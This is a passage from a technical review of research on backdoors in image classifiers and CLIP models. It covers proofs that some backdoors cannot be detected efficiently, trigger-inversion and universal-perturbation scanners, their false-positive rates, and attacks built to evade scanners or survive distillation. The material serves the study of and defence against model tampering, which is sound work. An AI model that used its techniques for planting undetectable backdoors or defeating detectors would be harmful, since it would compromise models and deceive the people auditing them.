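where |X| is the number of possible examples, α is the tolerated risk and r is 1 minus the guaranteed distance between the distributions.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are drawn at random from an enormous set, and backdoored examples from a secret thousandth of that set. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999. But until the training set is large enough to contain repeats, it looks like a list of unrelated random items in both cases, so a detector that doesn't know the secret part has no evidence to tell them apart.

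For a risk of 10% and a distance of at least 0.999, the bound requires at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images of CIFAR-10's size and 10⁹⁴² of MNIST's. The bound is small enough to meet in practice only for small tables of data, such as the Iris flower measurements, for which it is about 10.

These figures overstate the auditor's difficulty. They apply to a detector that must work for every clean distribution, including pure noise, and every sufficiently different P_b. The definition doesn't require the tampering to make the model respond to a trigger. In practice, photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and a useful trigger must be learnable in training. The bound also vanishes when clean and backdoored examples never overlap, and the single bright pixel in the corner of a digit nearly meets that condition.

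The result is more convincing as a warning about attackers who know the detector. Pichler and colleagues built a toy detector that projects the training data onto one direction and tests whether the result looks normal. An attacker who knew the direction flipped labels and shifted points while keeping the distribution of the projected values the same. With about half of the 150 points backdoored, the data still passed the test (p = 0.24), although the trained classifier had changed. They conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the attacker, but accept that detection can work in specific settings. They also complain that almost all published defenses were evaluated only on backdoored models, so their false-positive rates are unknown. The main trigger-inversion papers are exceptions.

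### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

Pichler and colleagues place no limit on the detector's computing power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers only efficient detectors, whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Every practical scanner is meant to be efficient in this sense.

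Their definition starts from an honest training algorithm. The attacker has another algorithm, which returns a classifier together with a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly and flip the classifier's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient scanner A,

| Pr[ A flags a backdoored classifier ] − Pr[ A flags an honest one ] |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. A scanner that flags 2% of honest classifiers would then flag almost exactly 2% of backdoored ones.

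In the black-box version of the definition, the scanner can only submit inputs and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone can plant such a backdoor in any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree, even if it can read the weights, so trigger inversion would not recover the planted trigger. But reading the weights might still reveal that someone had added something, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the addition.

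In the white-box version, the scanner has the weights and the training data, and the proofs cover only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. One applies a cosine in that layer, and its backdoor is undetectable if certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids are hard. Cryptographers already rely on those problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Its backdoor is undetectable if it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

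In the cosine networks, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same small key to every input, so the key has the form of a universal perturbation. An efficient search for universal perturbations cannot find one noticeably more often in backdoored networks than in honest ones, because the search would then be an efficient detector, which the theorem rules out.

Goldwasser and colleagues stress that their backdoors differ from natural adversarial examples. Anyone can search for a natural adversarial example, but finding the planted change requires the key. The planted change is also much smaller. For an input with n values, it grows only as a small power of n, while natural adversarial changes have a size of around √n. Unlike in the cats in hats example, where the two networks could be identical, planted and natural patterns here differ in size. Neural Cleanse tries to measure size,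 but no efficient algorithm can use this difference.

The paper calls its white-box result a proof of concept. Training an ordinary network adjusts all of its many layers, which might destroy a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights. The paper leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive.

### Hidden backdoors in pretrained image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to models closer to those that people download. Their result covers pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They tested a small convolutional network, the widely used ResNet-18 and a vision transformer.

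Their definition uses a game. A challenger secretly chooses a clean or a backdoored classifier and gives the scanner all its weights, and the scanner guesses which kind it is. The scanner's advantage is 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it is always right. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient scanner's advantage tends to 0 as the layers get wider.

The proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. In the version used here, the task is to distinguish pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. The belief that this is hard rests on the presumed hardness of the planted clique problem. If the sparse PCA assumption holds, a scanner that catches these backdoors must flag the clean classifiers in the game at nearly the same rate.

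Choudhary and colleagues make those clean classifiers by adding random noise to the weights of a pretrained network, and show that this hardly ever changes its answers. In their experiments, the noisy and original networks agreed on 97% to nearly 100% of images. They argue that a sound detector must therefore treat the two alike. This is reasonable if the question is whether a trigger exists. But an auditor who wants to know whether someone has altered the weights might consider unexplained noise suspicious in itself, and the theorem doesn't rule out a scanner that flags noisy networks and passes ordinary ones.

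The guarantee is also weaker than Goldwasser and colleagues' because it only requires the advantage to tend to 0, at no stated rate, so it gives no bound for a network of a particular size. In tests, the backdoor lowered ResNet-18's average accuracy from 86.8% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 94.3% to 85.2% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Someone who knew what accuracy to expect could often detect the backdoored network by counting its errors. The transformer lost less than 1.5 points on every dataset, so counting errors would be much less useful there.

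Three existing scanners did badly when Choudhary and colleagues ran them on ten backdoored and ten clean reference networks in each of nine settings. One was FeatureRE, which searches for triggers in a network's internal features.

| Scanner | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean reference networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
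| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were no better than chance overall. UNICORN did somewhat better. Among ResNet-18 networks trained on house numbers, it flagged nine of ten backdoored networks, but also four of ten clean ones.

Choudhary and colleagues also tested the triggers on the original, untampered networks. The average ASR was below 3% in six settings, but 12%, 19% and 29% in the others. The 19% average was for the transformer on CIFAR-10, where ASR varied so much across the ten runs that in at least one run the trigger must have worked on most images. In that run, the trigger was close to a natural backdoor before the attacker planted it.

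### How far the backdoor task is from the main task

Detection can also vary in difficulty. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the task a benign model learns with the one a backdoored model learns. It describes each task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, and measures the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The Indiana University team later contributed a version of this analysis, using total variation distance, to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI program.

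Like Wang and Zhao in *BackWeak*, Tang and colleagues count something as a backdoor only if its trigger fails on the benign model. This definition excludes natural backdoors, so the distance measures how well a planted backdoor is hidden within the main task. It cannot show whether a pattern of unknown origin was planted.

Their main result bounds the distance d:

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B)

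- Pr(B) is the share of ordinary inputs that the trigger is meant to flip.
- β reflects the poisoning rate. It compares how often triggered inputs appear in the backdoor task with how often their ordinary versions appear in the main task.
- κ is how many times rarer triggered inputs are than their ordinary versions in clean data.
- Δ measures how much the two tasks' outputs differ on triggered inputs.
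- Z is a scaling constant, close to 1 if the attack affects few inputs.

The bounds hold when κβ is at least 1. Suppose an attack targets one of ten equally common classes, so β is 0.1, and κ is about 400, close to Tang and colleagues' estimate for a BadNets trigger. The distance is then about 0.01 for any Δ. When triggered images are that unusual, making the model's outputs on them look more normal barely reduces the distance. To get closer to the main task, the attacker must use a trigger that produces fairly ordinary inputs and also keep the outputs similar.

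Most existing attacks do not achieve both. Tang and colleagues measured five of them on CIFAR-10, scaling the distance so that values near 1 mean almost no reduction. At the highest poisoning rate, BadNets scored 0.98. An attack that blends two ordinary images scored 1.00, because such blends rarely occur in clean data, even though the original images are natural. An attack that imitates the network's internal response to clean images scored 0.67. At the lowest rate it scored 0.18, but its ASR was only 8%.

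Tang and colleagues designed an attack to reduce the distance, and it scored 0.37 with an attack success rate of 99.9%. They say this is possible because benign models are already vulnerable to adversarial examples, which makes a planted backdoor easier to hide.

The TrojAI version adds two ways that imperfect training makes a backdoor easier to notice. The model may respond to rough copies of the trigger, which increases Pr(B), or give different answers on some inputs without the trigger, which increases β.

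Tang and colleagues report that backdoors at a smaller distance were harder to detect in experiments with six detection methods and four datasets. The distance is better for ranking attacks than for setting a limit on detection. At a distance of 0.01, a single random example from one of the two tasks gives almost no information about which task it came from, but a scanner can select and test thousands of inputs. Calculating the distance also requires the trigger and a benign model.

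### Detection of the triggers used in practice

These results show that some trigger defeats a given scanner, or that a specially built backdoor defeats all efficient ones. They don't imply that a typical planted trigger is hidden, and scanners often did well in the TrojAI competition. Reese and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Trigger-inversion scanners from the Purdue University team scored between 0.90 and 0.92 in four rounds of image classification in 2020 and 2021. The Indiana team's scanners scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds, so detection depended on the scanning method as well as the triggers.

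Competitors could develop their scanners on example models known to be backdoored or clean, which an auditor usually lacks. One such set had 144 backdoored and 144 clean street-sign classifiers. These examples gave competitors some information about what Pichler and colleagues call P_b. Reese and colleagues warn that trigger inversion can work poorly when an attacker designs the trigger to look like a benign pattern in the data.

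## Controlled comparisons of clean and backdoored models

Researchers study how a backdoor affects a model's universal perturbations by training their own clean and backdoored networks and running the same search on each. Experiments since 2020 consistently show that planting a trigger usually makes one class much easier to reach than the others. Results are much less consistent on how often clean networks also have such a class.

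### Smaller perturbations in backdoored networks

In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) observe that a UAP can mislead a backdoored model with a smaller change to the image than a clean model requires. They attribute this to the shortcut that planting a trigger creates.

Their scanner tests one class at a time in two stages. The first stage adapts Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm to compute a UAP v that makes the model classify images as a chosen class t. It uses about 300 clean images and stops when v makes the model misclassify more than 60% of them.

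The second stage splits v into a mask m and a pattern δ. From that starting point, it minimizes

L( f(x′), t ) − SSIM(x, x′) + ‖m‖₁

where x′ is the stamped image and SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two images look. Apart from the similarity term and the starting point, this is close to the Neural Cleanse search. The scanner then looks for a class whose final pattern is unusually small. In one backdoored network, the size was 4.49 for the target class and averaged 53.76 for the others. Clean networks of the same design averaged 44 on MNIST and 49 on CIFAR-10, so planting the trigger seems to have changed one class and left the rest much as they were.

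Xu and colleagues compared their scanner with Neural Cleanse on several sets of networks. In all the attacks, the trigger makes the network classify inputs from every class as a single target class.

| Networks | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| MNIST, small patch | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0 of 65 | 0 of 65 |
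| CIFAR-10, small patch | 122 of 130 | 128 of 130 |
| CIFAR-10, Latent Backdoor attack | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware attack | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, patch | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Traffic signs, clean | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Traffic signs, small patch | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

The main experiments cover 240 of these networks. According to the paper's tables, Universal Soldier found 171 of the 175 backdoored networks and Neural Cleanse found 148, although the paper's conclusion reports 157 of 160 for Universal Soldier. Most of the difference between the two methods comes from the input-aware attack, whose trigger covers the whole image and varies between images. Xu and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse starts from a random pattern, which barely changed during their runs. Its objective allows the pattern to change, so the settings may partly explain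 the result.

It is also unclear how much the UAP contributes to detection. Xu and colleagues say that a UAP computed for one network can be reused on others of similar design, and their timing (267 seconds per class on the ImageNet networks, compared with 1,154 for Neural Cleanse) appears to exclude the time needed to compute it. A UAP from another network contains no information about a backdoor that exists only in the network being tested. If reusing it works, the second stage must be what detects the backdoor, and the UAP is just a better starting point than random noise.

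The traffic-sign networks were the hardest case. Both scanners flagged a fifth of the clean ones, and Universal Soldier missed five backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse caught. Xu and colleagues attribute the misses to having only 300 images for 43 classes. Another cause may be that Universal Soldier shrank the natural patterns far more than the planted ones, as Tao and colleagues' optimizer also did, which leaves a smaller gap for a scanner to detect. Its patterns had an average size of 40 on clean traffic-sign networks, compared with 181 for Neural Cleanse, and 11 to 12 on backdoored ones, compared with 13 to 15 for Neural Cleanse.

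### Universal and single-image perturbations

Some tests do not rely on perturbation size. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compare the universal perturbation for a class with perturbations made for individual images. For each class k, they compute one small patch that changes the labels of images outside k without changing the labels of images in k. They also compute a separate patch for each image outside k that makes the network classify it as k. If k is the target of a backdoor, both kinds of patch should exploit the trigger's shortcut and affect the network in the same way. A clean network has no planted shortcut to make their effects alike.

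The test applies the universal patch to an image, then applies that image's own patch instead, and compares the resulting activations in one of the network's last layers. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In one plotted example, the similarities for the target class clustered near 1, while those for other classes and for clean networks spread around 0.

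Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained 85 clean and 85 backdoored networks, using three architectures, on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and nine groups of ImageNet classes. The triggers were dots, crosses, triangles and watermarks. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, the test flagged 82 of the backdoored networks and one clean network. It needed at most five clean images per class.

An auditor would have to choose that threshold without knowing which networks were backdoored. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the threshold with the outlier rule from Neural Cleanse. Their test then flagged 74 backdoored networks and 18 clean ones, a false positive rate of 21%. The rule as written in their paper also flags classes with unusually low similarity, which may account for some of the errors. Neural Cleanse itself did worse on the same networks, flagging 48 backdoored and 31 clean ones.

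The signal is also weaker when the backdoor is weaker. When the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the training data, the trigger worked on 30% of images and the test's AUC was 0.82. At 1% poisoning, the trigger worked on 82% of images and the AUC was 0.95.

Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, attack each sample image separately, without targeting a particular wrong label, and then add its perturbation to all the other images, instead of computing a universal perturbation. On a clean network, a perturbation made for one image should seldom work on another. On a backdoored network, the attack may find something like the trigger, which works on most images.

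They measure this in two ways. The fool rate is the share of all image–perturbation pairs in which the label changes. The fool concentration counts only changes to the most common new label:

FC = max over k of the share of pairs (i, j) with f(xᵢ + δⱼ) = k and f(xᵢ) ≠ k

Here δⱼ is the perturbation computed for image j. A high fool rate could mean that the network is fragile in general, while a high concentration indicates that the network tends to assign perturbed images to one class.

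The table gives the results for convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes.

| Trigger | Fool rate | Fool concentration |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Checkerboard patch | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Watermark | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Three altered pixels | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| One altered pixel | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Huster and Ekwedike expected the effect for patches and watermarks. A flat boundary in the space of images can separate stamped images from clean ones, so a single direction moves any image to the stamped side. They designed the two pixel triggers so that no such boundary would separate the images well, and were surprised that perturbations still transferred. These two triggers have the highest transfer rates in the table, so the effect does not depend on the trigger being a fixed addition to the image.

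On 40 Fashion-MNIST networks, half of them backdoored, the fool concentration had an AUC of 0.96. On the first three rounds of the TrojAI competition, which had more varied networks and some color-filter triggers, the AUCs were 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83.

### Noise tolerance of planted triggers

A network could in principle respond only to the exact trigger. Trigger inversion would then be unlikely to find it, because nearly all random starting points would provide no information about where the trigger was, and a step of normal size could overshoot it.

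In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues investigated why the search nevertheless works so well. They define a trigger's effective radius as the smallest change, within the area the trigger covers, that stops a stamped image from being classified as the target class, averaged over many images. A large radius means that many rough copies of the trigger also work.

They measured the trigger radius for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and ran Neural Cleanse on ten clean and ten backdoored networks for each attack. Triggers with a larger radius were generally easier to detect. The radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in Neural Cleanse's AUC across the attacks (r² = 0.60), a fairly strong relationship, though it rests on only ten points.

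The planted backdoor often still worked with more noise on its trigger than the main task could tolerate on its own features. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of most triggers, such as geometric shapes. The network can learn to recognize a square in a fixed place reliably, while noise more easily disrupts the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

They also prove that, in a simplified search over a single variable where the objective is made of straight-line pieces, a search from a random start is more likely to reach the best point when the region sloping toward it is wider. A real search has thousands of variables, so the theorem only illustrates the mechanism. Still, it fits the fact that recovered patterns often work even when their shape or color differs from the planted trigger's, since the search can stop anywhere in the region that triggers the backdoor.

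An attacker can remove this advantage and still have a working backdoor, so the tolerance is a property of common attacks that not every backdoor needs.

### Image-text models

More recent studies apply universal perturbations to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. One part of CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the lists for matching images and texts similar. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the closest match among user-supplied descriptions. Because these can be any descriptions, a scanner has no fixed set of classes to search one by one.

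Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune* (2026), therefore compute a single UAP that is not aimed at any class and see where the images go. They take the suspected target to be the class with the largest increase in its share of predictions:

target = the class y that maximizes P_adv(y) − P_clean(y)

P_adv is the share of images that the model assigns to y with the perturbation, and P_clean is the share without it. The researchers planted six kinds of backdoor in CLIP, each with "mushroom" as its target, and used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the list of descriptions. The table shows the increases in percentage points.

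| Attack | Increase for "mushroom" | Largest increase for another class |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (optimized patch) | 97.2 | 2.1 (agaric) |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 61.1 | 4.8 (doormat) |
| BadNets (noise patch) | 39.9 | 23.3 (echidna) |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 37.4 | 17.6 (agaric) |
| WaNet (warping) | 26.4 | 26.0 (agaric) |
| BadEncoder (white patch) | 4.2 | 0.6 (pillow) |

The method identified the target correctly every time, but the margin varied greatly. For the warping attack, the target led agaric, also a kind of mushroom, by less than half a percentage point. Sun and colleagues offer a proof that a UAP on a backdoored model will act like the trigger and send arbitrary images to the target class. But the proof assumes most of what it needs to show, namely that the trigger's direction is by far the easiest way to change the model's answer. In four of the six attacks, the UAP sent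 fewer than half of the images to the target class.

Identifying a backdoor's target class is also easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor, because the formula returns a class for any model, including a clean one. Sun and colleagues say that adversarial examples on clean models spread roughly evenly over the classes, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that UAPs made clean ImageNet networks assign most images to a few dominant labels. Errors concentrated in one class are therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the concentration is extreme.

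The UAP and the trigger led to the same answers through different features. When Sun and colleagues plotted CLIP's internal representations of images, those with the UAP and those with the trigger formed separate groups. This difference made the UAP a poor substitute for the trigger in repairing the models, although it was good enough to identify the target class. After they retrained selected neurons to ignore the UAP, the planted triggers still worked on an average of 53% of images. When they used a trigger recovered by inversion instead, the average fell below 1%.

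*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine whether a model has a backdoor. It considers a customer who pays a company to adapt CLIP to a particular task. The company leaves CLIP's two main parts unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the text descriptions to suit each image. The company can plant a backdoor in that network, where scanners that examine only the main parts would miss it.

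The scanner's search is a targeted UAP in the standard sense. For each candidate class t, it looks for one perturbation v that maximizes

the average over x of [ sₜ(x + v) − the highest s for any other class ],  with ‖v‖∞ ≤ 4/255

where sₜ is the model's score for class t. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that works almost every time, whereas CLIP-Inspector fixes the size and measures how well the pattern works. It uses 1,000 unlabeled pictures unrelated to the task and makes only about 32 adjustments per class. A class is suspicious if its pattern has a high ASR and the search made fast progress. The scanner reports a backdoor if the combined score of any class is at least two standard deviations above the mean.

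Jindal and colleagues trained one clean and four backdoored models on each of ten datasets. The backdoors used a faint optimized trigger (from a different attack also called BadCLIP), a blended overlay, a sparse faint pattern and a warp. CLIP-Inspector was right about 47 of the 50 models, missing two backdoored models and flagging one of the ten clean ones. The results by class imply that it also flagged the wrong class in one of the 38 backdoored models it caught. Its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.687 for Pixel and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which was no better than guessing. Over all 50 models, Neural Cleanse flagged 140 untouched classes, Pixel 55 and CLIP-Inspector 3.

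The gap can be large, as it was on Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects. In the model with the optimized trigger, the search reached an ASR of 95% for the target class and at most 28% for any other. In the clean model, the highest ASR for any class was about 34%. The search also worked when the planted trigger was outside its limits. The blended overlay changes pixels by at least 40 steps, ten times what the search allows, but the search found a much fainter pattern with an ASR of 99% on the same dataset. That this pattern could substitute for the trigger is consistent with planted backdoors responding to a wide range of patterns. Even when Jindal and colleagues trained backdoors to resist the search, it found the shortcut in eight of ten models, and the average ASR of the attackers' own trigger fell from 99% to 64%.

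The three errors occurred on datasets of aircraft models, textures and satellite images, on which even the clean models were often wrong. The flagged clean model was for aircraft, whose classes look very similar. The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers gave the scanner a list of at most 50 candidate classes that always included the true target. An auditor who didn't know the target would have to search all the classes. At the reported speed of up to an hour per 50 classes, searching 1,000 could take most of a day on a single high-end chip.

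### Dependence on the laboratory recipe

Training the clean and backdoored networks with the same architecture, data and settings is the right design for testing the effect of planting a trigger, because the trigger is then the most likely explanation for a consistent difference between the groups. The match isn't perfect, since some backdoored networks were a few percentage points less accurate on ordinary images, but that can hardly explain why a single class becomes so much easier to reach.

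The same design makes the false positive rates hard to apply elsewhere. Clean networks from one recipe often differ only in their random starting weights or a few training settings, so they tend to have similar natural patterns. The rate can change a lot with the recipe. Neural Cleanse flagged none of Xu and colleagues' 65 clean CIFAR-10 networks, but 18 of the 40 that Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained on the same images. The two studies used different architectures and scanner settings, and either could explain the difference. Someone scanning a downloaded network wouldn't know which rate to expect.

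Huster and Ekwedike tested how well their detector handled a change of recipe by calibrating it on one TrojAI round and using it on another. The AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 and was below 0.80 in five of the six combinations. All three rounds came from the same program and used computer-generated traffic signs, so the change was modest compared with moving to models from unrelated developers.

Some of the clean groups are also very small. CLIP-Inspector flagged one of ten clean models, which is compatible with a true false positive rate from under 1% to about 45%. Even with no false alarms among 65 networks, the true rate could be around 5%. The ImageNet experiments with Universal Soldier included no clean networks, so they give no false positive rate for the most realistic images in that study.

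Detection rates have a similar problem, because most of the triggers were squares, dots, crosses, watermarks or standard color filters. According to Zhu and colleagues, simple triggers like these tolerate noise and are easy for a gradient search to find. Studies that included more complex triggers, such as warps, usually found them harder to detect.

The false alarms on traffic signs may be the best guide to results outside these experiments. Xu and colleagues suggest that on datasets with many classes, ordinary features can be strong enough to produce perturbations about as small as a trigger. The traffic-sign networks sorted 32×32 images into 43 classes, while many downloadable classifiers sort much larger images into 1,000 classes.

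## Attacks that use a universal perturbation as the trigger

Most controlled experiments use simple triggers that have little effect on a clean network. Some attackers instead compute a UAP, which already works on a clean model, and then poison another model's training to strengthen its response to the pattern. The trigger's effect can then come partly from the model's natural vulnerability and partly from the poisoning, and the attack success rate doesn't show how much each contributes.

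### Why attackers choose a universal perturbation

*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early attack of this kind, on networks that recognize actions in video clips. The attacker may alter some training videos but must leave the labels correct, which makes it hard to teach the network an arbitrary trigger. The network can learn the label "applying makeup" from the action in the video and ignore a patch in the corner. If the attacker could instead stamp a patch on a handwritten 1 and label it "5", the network would have to rely on the patch to predict that label. An existing attack with correct labels and a fixed patch had an ASR of 78% on CIFAR-10, but only 1.1% on UCF-101, a collection of clips showing 101 kinds of action.

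To overcome this, Zhao and colleagues optimized an adversarial patch for the target class on a clean network. They then added the patch to 30% of the target class's training videos, or 0.3% of the whole training set. The patch covered 0.8% of each frame and had an ASR of 82%. Across ten choices of target class, its ASR ranged from 70% to 91%, while the fixed patch's ASR never exceeded 4%. They explain that the optimized patch contains information that suits the target class.

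Part of the 82% ASR came from faint noise added to the poisoned videos to make their ordinary content less useful for learning. Without the noise, the optimized patch still reached 61%, compared with 2% for a random patch and 0% for a fixed one.

The attack success rate stayed above 60% when Zhao and colleagues poisoned between 20% and 70% of the target class, but fell to nearly zero when they poisoned all of it. They suspect that the network then learned almost nothing about the class's original features, which the patch imitates. If so, the trigger depended on features the network had to learn from clean videos.

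They also ran Neural Cleanse on a backdoored network, and the anomaly index stayed below 2. They think the target class did not stand out because the patterns Neural Cleanse found for other classes affected the network in much the same way as the planted patch.

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a UAP, mainly for concealment, to attack diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The attacker trains the model to produce one chosen picture whenever the starting noise contains the trigger. People can see earlier triggers, such as a gray box or a pair of glasses, and two defenses, Elijah and TERD, can reconstruct them by trigger inversion. A UAP is faint, works across many images and models, and has no clear shape for inversion to recover. Han and colleagues report that their trigger evades both defenses and, at low poisoning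 rates, succeeds more often than earlier triggers.

The diffusion-model attack uses a perturbation computed with the help of an image classifier, which the perturbation can fool without any poisoning. But nothing in an untampered diffusion model links the perturbation to the attacker's chosen picture, so nearly all of the attack's success probably comes from planting the backdoor. The video attack is harder to judge because its patch already pushes clean networks toward the attacker's target class.

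### How much of the success rate comes from poisoning

Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model shows how much of its success comes from poisoning. For example, a hypothetical trigger might have an ASR of 70% on a clean model and 95% on a poisoned one. Reporting only the 95% would make it look as if poisoning caused almost all of the trigger's success. Only the increase of 25 percentage points, about a quarter of the final rate, should be credited to poisoning. If the trigger still works on every image it flipped on the clean model, poisoning was nonetheless effective on the 30% of images where the trigger had failed, because it made the trigger work on 83% of them.

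Even the 25 points may overstate how much poisoning strengthens the trigger, because poisoning can make a model favor the target class whether or not the trigger is present. Suppose the clean model assigns 1% of unstamped images from other classes to the target class, and the poisoned model assigns 26%. The trigger then adds 69 points in both models, so poisoning has biased the model toward the target class without making the trigger more effective.

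When an attack poisons training data, the best clean model to use as a control is a new one trained in the same way on unpoisoned data. The attacker's own clean model is a worse control because the attacker fitted the pattern to it, so the pattern probably works better on it than on a new model.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how often their patch succeeds on a clean model. The failure of the fixed patch shows that poisoning was not enough, but the optimized patch might have achieved much of its 61% without any poisoning. They also mention an ASR of 68% with only 0.001% of the dataset poisoned, but that percentage is probably a misprint, since 0.001% of their roughly 10,000 training videos is a tenth of one video. If it were correct, it would suggest that the patch has a strong effect even on a clean model.

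### BackWeak's test of earlier attacks

In *BackWeak* (November 2025), Wang and Zhao apply the clean-model test to attacks on knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher". A user might download a teacher and distill it with clean images. Ordinary backdoors seldom pass to the student this way, because its training data doesn't include the teacher's responses to the trigger.

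Two earlier attacks try to get around this problem. ADBA (2021) trains the teacher alongside a simulated student. SCAR, described in *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), trains the teacher to correctly classify images stamped with the trigger, so that the backdoor appears only in the students. Both attacks optimize their triggers to push images toward a target class, which produces something close to a targeted UAP. Wang and Zhao suspected that these triggers would also work on students of an untampered teacher.

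They measure what they call the trigger-induced target gain:

gain = Pr[ k(x′) = t ] − Pr[ k(x) = t ]

Here x′ is the stamped image, k gives the model's label and t is the target class. They call a trigger weak if its gain on a benign model is at most about 10 percentage points.

Wang and Zhao re-implemented ADBA and compared it with their own attack, BackWeak, which deliberately starts with a weak trigger. The table shows the results for the teachers on CIFAR-10 and 50 ImageNet classes.

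| Attack and dataset | ASR, benign teacher | ASR, tampered teacher | Gain from trigger, tampered teacher | Accuracy, benign → tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 71.3 points | 90.6% → 73.8% |
| ADBA, ImageNet | 1.2% | 90.1% | 17.6 points | 74.1% → 27.3% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 100.0% | 89.0 points | 90.6% → 88.0% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet | 5.8% | 99.9% | 94.8 points | 74.1% → 71.7% |

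On CIFAR-10, ADBA raised the teacher's ASR by only 3 points, and the gain from the trigger fell from 85 points on the benign teacher to 71 on the tampered one. Wang and Zhao also distilled nine students from each teacher, using three architectures and three distillation methods. In six of the nine pairs, the trigger worked better on the student of the benign teacher. They conclude that ADBA here was closer to constructing a UAP than to planting a true backdoor, and these results support that conclusion.

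On ImageNet, ADBA mostly planted a strong bias toward one class. The ASR rose from 1% to 90%, but the trigger added only 18 points on the tampered teacher, which implies that this teacher assigned roughly 72% of clean images to the target class without any trigger. Its accuracy of 27% fits that estimate. The settings may be partly responsible, because Wang and Zhao kept the trigger about three times fainter than the faintest one ADBA's designers had tried.

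BackWeak passes the test on both datasets, and planting accounts for about 95 points of its ASR. Even a plain white 5×5 patch worked on CIFAR-10. Its gain on the benign teacher was 0.6 points, but after tampering its ASR was 98.5% on the teacher and 75% to 91% on the students. A backdoor can therefore survive distillation when its trigger is not a UAP.

Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version of SCAR, which they call OSCAR, that leaves out the simulated student. The table shows how the results on CIFAR-10 varied with the limit on how much the trigger could change a pixel, in brightness steps out of 255. The student ASRs are for the most common distillation method, in which the student copies the teacher's outputs.

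| Largest pixel change | Gain on benign teacher | ASR on OSCAR teacher | ASR on its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 points | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 69.7 points | 1.4% | 32.5% |
| 24 | 88.0 points | 1.5% | 61.2% |
| 32 | 89.8 points | 1.5% | 87.1% |

The attack succeeded only when the trigger was already a strong UAP. When Wang and Zhao replaced it with BackWeak's weak trigger, the ASR on the students was about 2%. They conclude that SCAR succeeds by hiding a strong UAP in the teacher and does not plant a truly transferable backdoor. On this account, the tampering makes the teacher appear safe by training it to resist the UAP. The student does not inherit that resistance, so it remains naturally vulnerable.

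This is convincing for OSCAR but less so for SCAR itself. When Chen and colleagues removed the simulated student from their method, the ASR fell from 99.9% to 83% on one type of student, from 99% to 52% on another and from 86% to 31% on a third. Simulating the student clearly helps the attack, but it may do so by strengthening the student's response to the trigger or only by stopping the teacher's resistance from passing to the student.

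Testing SCAR's trigger on students of a benign teacher would help decide between these explanations. Chen and colleagues list an ASR of 0% for benign models but do not say which trigger they used, if any. An ASR of 0% would be surprising for SCAR's own trigger, since they optimized it to work on a benign teacher and its student.

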